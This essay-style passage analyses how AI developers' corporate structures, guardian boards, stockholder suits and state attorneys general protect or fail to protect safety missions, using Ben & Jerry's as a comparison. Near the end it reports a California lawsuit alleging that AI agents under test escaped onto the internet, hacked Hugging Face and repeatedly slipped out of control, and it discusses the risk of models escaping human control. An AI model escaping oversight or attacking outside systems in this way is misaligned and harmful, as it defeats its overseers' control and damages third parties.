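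Older companies also provide some evidence against the view that investors, partners and staff will inevitably defeat any design. The Harvard chapter cites research on businesses owned by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe. These businesses have been fairly successful commercially, and they seem to resist pressure for profit better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little such distance. But probably few foundation-owned companies have depended as heavily on outside capital and scarce staff as an AI developer does.

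Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that design still matters. It classes Anthropic as a business that exists mainly to pursue a social mission, under a trust that takes no profit, and the restructured OpenAI as one that mainly earns money for a charity to spend. Even if both face the same commercial pressure, a director at a company of the first kind can't justify a risky release on the grounds that the profits will fund charitable work such as hospitals.

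Employees who are hard to replace can also use their leverage in favor of safety. Fan and Nguyen attribute Anthropic's founding to researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns. In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI resigned, and Fan and Nguyen take the loss of safety staff as a sign that the company's structure wasn't working. But these people left in small groups, often after losing the argument, and the few dozen who had already gone had far less influence than the seven hundred employees who threatened to leave together.

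The argument therefore shows that a board with legal power but no allies will probably lose a serious fight, but not that every board must lack allies. Directors who expect to delay a model someday can keep enough cash to survive the delay, buy computing power from several suppliers, and tell staff in advance what would make the board stop a release. Anthropic already has the cash and the suppliers, but it is harder to know what its staff would do.

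### When safety pays

A company would need fewer allies if caution were profitable. Customers don't want a system that leaks their data or deletes their files, and a reputation for safety attracts researchers whom rivals would pay heavily to hire. If enough customers and recruits value safety, the superstakeholders have a reason, as shareholders, to protect the mission.

Anthropic's growth is consistent with this. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. But it is hard to tell customers who value safety from those who just want a capable model. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi links to users' dislike of several Anthropic models and a strong release by OpenAI. Some observers blamed the season instead. If thezvi is right, customers were responding mainly to how useful the models were.

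Safety stops being profitable when the benefits go mostly to people who are not customers, employees or stockholders. Suppose the three-month delay costs Anthropic $5 billion, and a disaster would wipe out the company's entire value, about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. The delay is worth it to stockholders if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 220. If the disaster would also do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else, then counting that harm, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance by at least about 1 in 4,200.

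Between those two figures, waiting is good for the world but bad for Anthropic's stockholders. The $20 trillion is invented, and the calculation leaves out what the public would lose by waiting for a useful model. But the gap exists whenever a disaster would hurt outsiders, and it grows with the size of the possible disaster. The commercial case for safety is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that Anthropic and OpenAI say worry them most.

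Buyers also have to be able to see the difference. A customer can tell that a model writes bad code, but not that its developer spent three extra months checking whether it behaves differently when being tested. A rival that skips the check just looks faster if nothing goes wrong that year. Some safety measures, such as refusing requests that are probably harmless, even annoy customers.

### Founders in place of investors

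Founder LLC's votes block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described. This protection is valuable, but most of the pressure that Weiss and the Harvard chapter describe does not depend on stockholders' votes. The company still has to pay for computing, its employees still watch the share price, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money.

The arrangement also gives formal votes to people who already had leverage because they were hard to replace. That may be good if the founders care more about safety than a typical fund manager does, which is very likely. But they may also believe that staying ahead of other laboratories is the safest course, in which case they would push for speed even without pressure from investors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to rivals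 if it can't achieve this.

The trustees could disagree, and they elect most of the board. But thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The exact terms remain unclear, but if he is right, the power to override the trustees has passed from outside investors to the people who were the Harvard chapter's main concern. Employees might use that power to defend the mission against mistaken trustees, or to protect the value of their shares during a long delay.

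## The view that guardians answerable to nobody can harm their own mission

According to Weiss and the Harvard Law Review chapter, guardians will probably give in when money, computing power or staff are at stake. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians who use their powers boldly could both hurt investors and set back the mission.

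Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians will look after society. A company that installs guardians assumes that they will and that directors chosen by investors won't. Most people who control other people's money answer to somebody who can replace them, as a fund manager answers to clients. But guardians are "agents without principals", because humanity can't instruct or fire them.

An ordinary company can use profit to judge and reward its leaders. It can pay a chief executive in shares and hire a new one if the share price collapses. There is no similar measure of how much a company benefits humanity. In the example of the three-month delay, nobody would see the disaster that the delay prevented, so a company can't give guardians a bonus for wise delays or dismiss them for pointless ones. Guardians still have their consciences and reputations, but these can push someone toward a dramatic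 stand as easily as toward a useful one.

Fried and Reiter accept that losses to investors don't prove that guardians have failed. If guardians cost investors $1 billion and the mission advances, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. They call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They think this has happened twice, first at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and then at OpenAI in 2023.

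### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for both profit and progressive causes. By 1999, the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's the next year and agreed to let an independent board protect its social mission.

The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors elected their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in a way that most directors reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and every employee reported to its chief executive.

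These directors therefore had much less power than OpenAI's board, which from 2019 controlled the whole business. But Unilever couldn't vote the directors out, even though it owned all the shares.

For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open after the directors objected. Ben & Jerry's also released flavors supporting causes such as action on climate change. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but Unilever's investors had little reason to notice.

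### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, including the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit, the Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020, the directors told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements in the territories.

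Zinger kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter say he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location. If so, Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only if it also left Israel.

On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this promise against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC the statement did not reflect their position.

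Unilever came under pressure almost at once. A State Department spokesman criticized the movement to boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued in the United States. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, told its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced that he would retire.

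In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him what he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his sales, but after the settlement he no longer needed anyone's permission to continue them.

### Lawsuits and a new board

The directors sued Unilever that July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent, and to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative. A 2023 amendment set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

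The settlement soon caused new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations, breaking its promise about the almonds and suppressing Ben & Jerry's public statements. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight.

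Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two members the owner had appointed.

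Early in 2026, the former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation won a ruling in March allowing it to join the case. The foundation said Magnum had stopped funding it, while Magnum said it was committed to continuing the funding.

On 21 August, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Ten days later, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that three new independent directors had joined the board. The board had five independent members by late October, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. By then, Cohen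 and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and share ownership with its employees, but Magnum said Ben & Jerry's was not for sale.

People still disagree about whether Ben & Jerry’s social mission has survived. Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the issue for Cohen was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company spokesperson pointed to recent campaigns on refugees, voting rights and immigration enforcement, according to Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026).

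### What Ben & Jerry's can prove

Fried disclosed in the paper that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses, but he did not name the dispute or the side that hired him. The paper also relies heavily on Unilever's court filings and describes Mittal as "anti-Israel", so its account of the directors' motives deserves some caution. The main events, however, are on the public record.

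The losses to Unilever's investors are harder to establish than the paper's summary suggests. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever released disappointing financial results around the time of the boycott announcement, but their $10 billion figure is roughly the whole fall in the company's market value, and the Business Insider headline they cite for it attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months, so even more causes other than the boycott could have contributed.

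The pension funds' sales were small for a company worth about $150 billion. New York's fund held $111 million, less than a tenth of 1%, and Gioino puts the total for all the states at almost $1 billion. Jope's departure also followed a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. The boycott took up Unilever managers' time, led to legal fees and damaged the company's goodwill, but nobody has shown that investors lost billions because of it.

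It is also unclear how much the directors hurt their own cause. If they had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his license and kept selling. Their decision made his sales permanent, which was worse for their cause, but he had already been selling for more than thirty years. They also won a promise of at least $20 million for almonds over a decade, though they later accused Unilever of breaking it. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case the announcement achieved part of what they wanted.

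The later consequences were more damaging. The directors lost their seats, and the foundation lost its funding. The board had once kept a factory open, but none of the people who had defended it were still members. The boycott may not have caused all of this, but it began the open conflict.

Unilever could defeat the directors because it controlled the money, the staff and the company's assets. The directors could start a fight with their owner but lacked the power to win it. The Ben & Jerry's case is therefore also evidence for Weiss's view, since the people with practical leverage prevailed. Guardians with more power might have stopped the sales, whether or not that was a good idea.

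The owner also eventually replaced guardians who supposedly answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter reply that the former directors are challenging the bylaw changes, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. Directors can do a lot of damage in that time, but their replacement suggests that formal independence may not last once an owner is determined to end it.

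The strongest part of the case is about what the mission means. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission covered things like sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and had to be "nonpartisan", so the Israeli decision fell outside it. But the company's articles also refer to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the directors could reasonably read that as covering the territories. Both readings are defensible. Unilever had agreed to a broad statement of purpose, and twenty years later different people used it for something Unilever had not expected and could not easily stop.

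OpenAI's mission is at least as broad. A guardian could use "benefits all of humanity" to justify delaying a model, releasing it sooner, or refusing to sell to a particular government. Some of these decisions would have little to do with safety as the founders understood it. A guardian who cares intensely about one of them might use up the goodwill the board will need when a model is dangerous.

But a repeat of the Ben & Jerry's case is less likely at an AI company. Ben & Jerry's directors took a public position on one of the world's most divisive conflicts, through a product with no close connection to it. Delaying a model because of a doubtful test would be much closer to the company's own work, and customers would have less reason to take sides.

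### Companies that foundations and trusts already control

Many companies controlled by foundations or trusts are successful, which needs explaining if guardians are so risky. Fried and Reiter say that none of these companies combines profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit.

| Company | Who controls it | Why Fried and Reiter set it aside |
|---|---|---|
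| Hershey | A trust with about 80% of the votes | The trust needs profits to support a school |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | The foundation needs profits for medical research and charity |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | It has no outside investors |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the voting shares | It has no outside investors |
| Mozilla | A nonprofit foundation that owns the whole company | It has no outside investors |

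Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school. If they appointed directors who gave up profits for some other cause, the school would lose money along with the other stockholders. Even so, Fried and Reiter cite research by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff that found agency costs at Hershey, meaning losses that arise when people managing others' money follow their own preferences. So guardians can cause such losses even when their purpose is easy to measure.

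Novo Nordisk's foundation has wider purposes, including support for the company's own research, but most of them still depend on dividends. The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg concluded that the company maximizes its cash flow much as its competitors do. Fried and Reiter think the same reasoning covers most of the Danish companies that foundations control. The economist Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale have studied these companies, which include the brewer Carlsberg.

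This answers part of the objection. It also makes the Harvard chapter's evidence on foundation-owned companies less reassuring, because a foundation that depends on dividends benefits from commercial success. The evidence shows that a business can do well without ordinary owners, but not whether guardians will give up large profits for a mission or whether the mission gains when they do. A better test would follow these companies through decisions where purpose and profit clearly conflicted.

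Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla are harder to dismiss. Fried and Reiter attribute double trouble to guardians having no incentive to serve the mission and nobody to answer to. The same is true of guardians of companies without investors, and of the directors of many ordinary charities. If a lack of accountability were enough to make guardians harm their mission, many of these organizations should show it. If they don't, the trouble probably comes from conflict with investors, and guardians might avoid it by choosing carefully when to oppose them.

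Writers also disagree about where OpenAI belongs in this comparison. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish businesses that earn money for a nonprofit from businesses that a nonprofit controls so that they follow its mission. Fried and Reiter put Hershey in the first group and OpenAI Group in the second, whereas the Bloomberg Government article placed OpenAI nearer the first. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors come to see the company mainly as a source of money, OpenAI will resemble Novo Nordisk. Its guardians would then be unlikely to start a serious conflict with investors, but also unlikely to stop a profitable release.

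### OpenAI as the second failure

Fried and Reiter's other example is Altman's firing in 2023. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and ended up with Altman back in charge. Several researchers who seemed to care most about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

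The New York Times reported an exchange that strongly supports this view. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die, and a director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. A director answerable to investors would be very unlikely to say that. The reply was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, but it shows why people with money or jobs at stake might find such a board frightening.

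Fried and Reiter say that the directors "apparently" acted at least partly out of concern for safety. WilmerHale, in its summary, and Toner, in her account, dispute this and cite a loss of trust in Altman. Fried and Reiter concede that the motives may be unknowable but argue that the result was the same either way. They are partly right, because the directors also failed to get a chief executive they could supervise.

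But if the main issue was trust, the firing is weaker evidence about open-ended missions. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they don't believe, sometimes badly. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused such a crisis, and they are probably right, since those investors would have objected in advance. But those investors might also have protected a chief executive who was misleading the board.

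OpenAI's investors were at risk of losing money for several days but don't seem to have lost any. The company's valuation had risen about tenfold by March 2026, although some of that increase came from new investment. The effect on safety is also hard to measure, because some safety researchers might have left even without the firing, and those who started their own companies may have continued their safety work there.

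That leaves two failures, one of which only partly fits the theory. Guardians' successes are also easy to miss. When a board quietly persuades an owner to keep a factory open or test a product for another month, there is no lawsuit for scholars to study. Fried and Reiter say that guardians will not always cause double trouble and might work well indefinitely. They have shown that a risk exists, but there is too little evidence to estimate its size.

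They don't expect this to happen at OpenAI soon. The directors who joined after 2023 were presumably meant to behave differently, and those directors know that key engineers can leave. They think the real danger comes from the directors' successors, whom nobody can predict. Gioino quotes Fried as saying that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term".

That advice suits an ice-cream company better than one whose most important decisions may come within a few years. If Christiano's estimate of the risk over the next three years is even roughly right, it is more dangerous for guardians to do too little in 2027 than too much in 2045.

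### Would an override help?

Fried and Reiter recommend that companies with guardians also have something like Anthropic's stockholder override. Guardians who know that a large majority of investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. Fried and Reiter argue that investors would be unlikely to use the override if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention.

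The override works best when everyone can see whether the danger is real. After an inconclusive test, trustees who wanted to wait would have to guess how investors would read the result, and might give up a delay that was right. Fried and Reiter accept a higher risk that guardians will do too little in exchange for a lower risk that they will do too much.

Six months before Anthropic's listing, Fried and Reiter wrote that they expected a listing to dilute the founders, making it harder for them to block the override. Instead, Founder LLC's votes may let the founders block any override that still exists. If so, the trustees could ignore outside investors as long as they kept the founders' support, which is close to the independence that Fried and Reiter warn against.

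Fried and Reiter predict that few other companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati have not installed guardians at their new companies. Both had watched OpenAI's board nearly destroy the company, so their choice fits the prediction, but the difficulty of raising money with such a structure could also explain it.

### Rivals without guardians

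Even wise guardians might achieve little if competing companies have none. Fried and Reiter argue that when a company with guardians gives up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, competitors without them will rush to take it. Engineers who dislike the decision can take the abandoned project to a rival or start their own company. Fried and Reiter also note that by 2026 several developers had caught up with OpenAI or perhaps passed it, so holding OpenAI back would do less for the public than it might have done in 2023.

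How much this matters depends partly on the size of the company's lead. If a company five months ahead of everyone else delays its model for three months, it will still release first, and the world will get three more months to prepare. If its closest rival is only one month behind, the world gains one month, and the company loses customers over the next two.

It also depends on the kind of danger. If a model could help someone build a weapon, one company's restraint does little good once a rival sells a model that gives the same help. An escape from human control is different, because each company's model adds its own risk. If two companies' models each had a 1% chance of escaping this year, stopping one would roughly halve the total risk, provided the other company didn't become more reckless in response. Fried and Reiter treat caution mainly as a lost sale that a rival can pick up, so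 their argument applies better to weapons than to escapes.

A leading company's caution might also influence its rivals. Toner's paper argued that ChatGPT's release led other companies to hurry, and caution might spread in the same way. If a leading company delays a model because of a test result and says so, employees elsewhere can ask whether their own company has run that test, and customers and officials may start to expect it.

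But companies find it harder to copy a rival's delay than its release, because delaying means giving up revenue that a release might protect. Anthropic hoped to lead by example, but it has weakened its commitment to pause development, which no longer applies if a competitor has released a comparable or better model.

Guardians are therefore most likely to do good when their company is well ahead, or when the danger comes from its own systems. Fried and Reiter think that guardians at only one or two companies will probably bring the public little benefit, and advise regulators not to count on most companies to install them voluntarily.

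## Who outside the company can enforce the mission

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, concluded that self-regulation will not withstand profit incentives and that governments must act. They had sat on a board that investors could not vote out, and it still lost its fight with the chief executive. If they are right, a better-designed board won't be enough, and someone outside the company must be able to hold it to its promises. Unlike any guardian, governments can also bind every developer in their territory at once, so a company that runs a safety test doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips it.

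*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different legal structures, and concluded that all three end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest". That conclusion is probably too strong, because OpenAI's charity kept control of the business in 2025. But the charity needed the help of two state attorneys general to do so, which supports Toner and McCauley's argument.

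To enforce a mission, an outsider needs a legal right to complain and enough information to know when to use it, and few people have both.

### Stockholders

In Delaware, only stockholders can sue the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance profit against its public benefit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, the people a company affects have no claim of their own. If a badly tested model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue over the damage under ordinary law, but it could not sue over the board's decision to put revenue ahead of testing.

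A stockholder who did sue would probably lose, because the law gives informed and disinterested directors wide discretion. In the example of the three-month delay, the stockholder would have the strongest case against directors who had never asked to see the inconclusive test.

Section 365 also makes it hard to collect damages from directors. Delaware companies can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to meet the balancing requirement doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says it does. A company that wanted its directors to take the requirement more seriously could therefore write into its charter that neglecting the public benefit is a breach of loyalty.

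Under Section 367, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

This makes a large difference at Anthropic. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers, and 2% of them at $26 billion. (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, which would put 2% at $30 billion, but that figure appears to include shares Anthropic has not yet issued.) Before the listing, hardly anyone except Anthropic's biggest backers could have reached 2%. At the first day's closing price, about 20,600 shares would be enough, and small investors can pool theirs.

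An advocacy group with a few million dollars could now buy enough shares to gain the right to sue. It would normally need to own them before the board made the disputed decision, because that is the usual rule for stockholders who sue on a company's behalf. Some employees would also qualify. They are among the few people likely to know that a board had ignored a test, though suing an employer is a drastic step. Amazon could sue too, even though it has no general vote, because the right to sue under section 367 depends on share ownership rather than voting rights.

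The lower threshold helps stockholders who want more profit just as much. An investor who thought Anthropic had waited too long over a doubtful test could claim that the board had failed to balance profit and mission properly. Such investors probably outnumber those who would sue to protect the mission, and a falling share price would give them a loss to cite. But section 365 protects a cautious board as well as a reckless one. Mission lawsuits will probably be easier to bring after the listing, but not much easier to win.

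OpenAI Group is still private, so its stockholders must own 2% of its stock to sue over its mission, a stake worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more than that, but it can replace the directors without going to court. If OpenAI lists in 2027, the threshold will fall to $2 million of stock.

A listing also brings a company under securities law, which lets investors sue over misleading statements. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) calls the disclosure rules for public companies the "obvious governance lever" for AI. For safety, these rules may matter more than section 367. A company that tells investors it runs certain tests takes a legal risk if it doesn't run them. But the rules punish only misleading statements, so a company can lower its legal risk by describing a danger in its prospectus, as Anthropic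 did at some length, and still do the dangerous thing it described.

### State attorneys general

Charities have no stockholders, so state attorneys general act for the people a charity is meant to serve. California's attorney general has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, and this power covers charities incorporated elsewhere that operate in the state, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Others can usually only ask the attorney general to act. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, for example, called for an investigation and a halt to OpenAI's restructuring.

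The California memorandum, which the California Department of Justice negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, continuing access to the company. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available every quarter. OpenAI must set an agenda with his office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations. OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

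The memorandum gives Bonta's office less help with safety decisions than with corporate ones. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review major changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change to the mission or a loss of the Foundation's control, and not to examine a safety test. The attorney general gets notice of these changes but cannot veto them, so he would have to go to court to stop one. In the three-month example, his office might first hear of the dispute at a quarterly meeting, after the model had gone on sale.

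Two signatories of the 2025 open letter foresaw this problem. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the mission needed an independent enforcer with the "resources and incentives" to protect the public, and suggested either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. The memorandum did not create a commission. An attorney general's staff have many other charities and companies to watch, and OpenAI can spend far more on a dispute than they can.

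Outside critics do some of the monitoring. Eleven months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the 20 concessions the two states had won and found that the public could not check many of them. It found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, and OpenAI had not published the contract that defines the Safety and Security Committee's approval right. The memorandum entitles the attorney general to a copy of that contract, so his office should know more than the critics.

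On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes some safeguards from its models during testing and that it assured the public it kept the tests under strict control. It also claims that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

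The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the practices at issue. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

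The fines could be small relative to OpenAI's revenue. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, which is about $400,000 every four minutes. A court might count many more violations, and an order for OpenAI to redesign its testing or surrender profits would cost the company much more than the fines.

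The lawsuit offers only limited support for OpenAI's corporate design. Bonta could have sued an ordinary corporation over the same attack, because both claims rest on laws that apply to any business, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances. The Foundation, the charity that should have been supervising OpenAI's testing, is also a defendant, and any fine it paid would come out of money meant for charity.

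The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. According to a passage quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the complaint is accurate, the attorney general did not get the information he needed, even with regular meetings and a written promise of timely information.

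Attorneys general with no special power over the Foundation have acted too. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states, including Texas and Florida, wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe.

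Anthropic has no controlling charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission the way Bonta supervises OpenAI's. But its structure does not protect it from consumer and nuisance laws if one of its models causes similar damage. These laws are broad and many officials can enforce them, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong. That works for harms a company can repair or pay for, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

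### Founders and donors

Donors to a charity sometimes try to enforce its purpose themselves. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of stealing a charity. He wanted more than $130 billion paid back to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

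On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he could not sue over harm from before August 2021 on the first claim or August 2022 on the second. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

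The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission and whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk's gifts came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*) and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Later that summer, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described an appeal to that court by his company xAI, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

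Deadlines for filing a lawsuit are a serious problem for anyone trying to stop amoral drift, because drift is gradual. A donor who sued in 2019, when OpenAI first took investors' money, would have faced a company that still capped profits and promised to put its charter first. By the time the change was obvious, some of the deadlines might have passed. A donor who wants to enforce a mission would do better to attach written conditions to the gift and sue over the first clear breach. Anthropic raised its money from investors, so it has no donors who could bring a case like Musk's.

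Donors can also have mixed motives. OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk lost, but the trial gave the public some information about OpenAI's safety oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its questions had delayed others. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

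### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk's own xAI shows how easily a company can drop a legal commitment when nobody is checking. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over that company's mission.

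The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported on it. A Dailymotion summary of the CNBC report credits a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, with the discovery and cites experts who said xAI had never published the expected impact reports. In May 2025, one of Musk's lawyers still called xAI a benefit corporation in court papers, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one. Even Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, which accuses AI companies of using the legal form for "ethics-washing", described xAI as a PBC after it had given up that status.

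The documents were in Nevada's public records for over a year, where anyone could have looked them up. Few people had any reason to, and the missing reports apparently alarmed no one. If xAI had never claimed to be a benefit corporation, the public would at least have known the company's actual status.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group could not make the same change as quietly. Delaware's rules for PBCs don't require a special vote to give up PBC status, so an ordinary charter amendment would probably be enough. But at Anthropic, the Trust's directors could block the amendment, and the company would have to disclose it to its public stockholders, who would vote on it. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to change its stated mission and would have to notify California's attorney general in advance.

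### What public rules ask of governance

Several recent measures would bring outsiders into AI companies' safety governance. Illinois' SB 315 calls for independent audits. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have private bodies certify AI developers under state supervision, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state.

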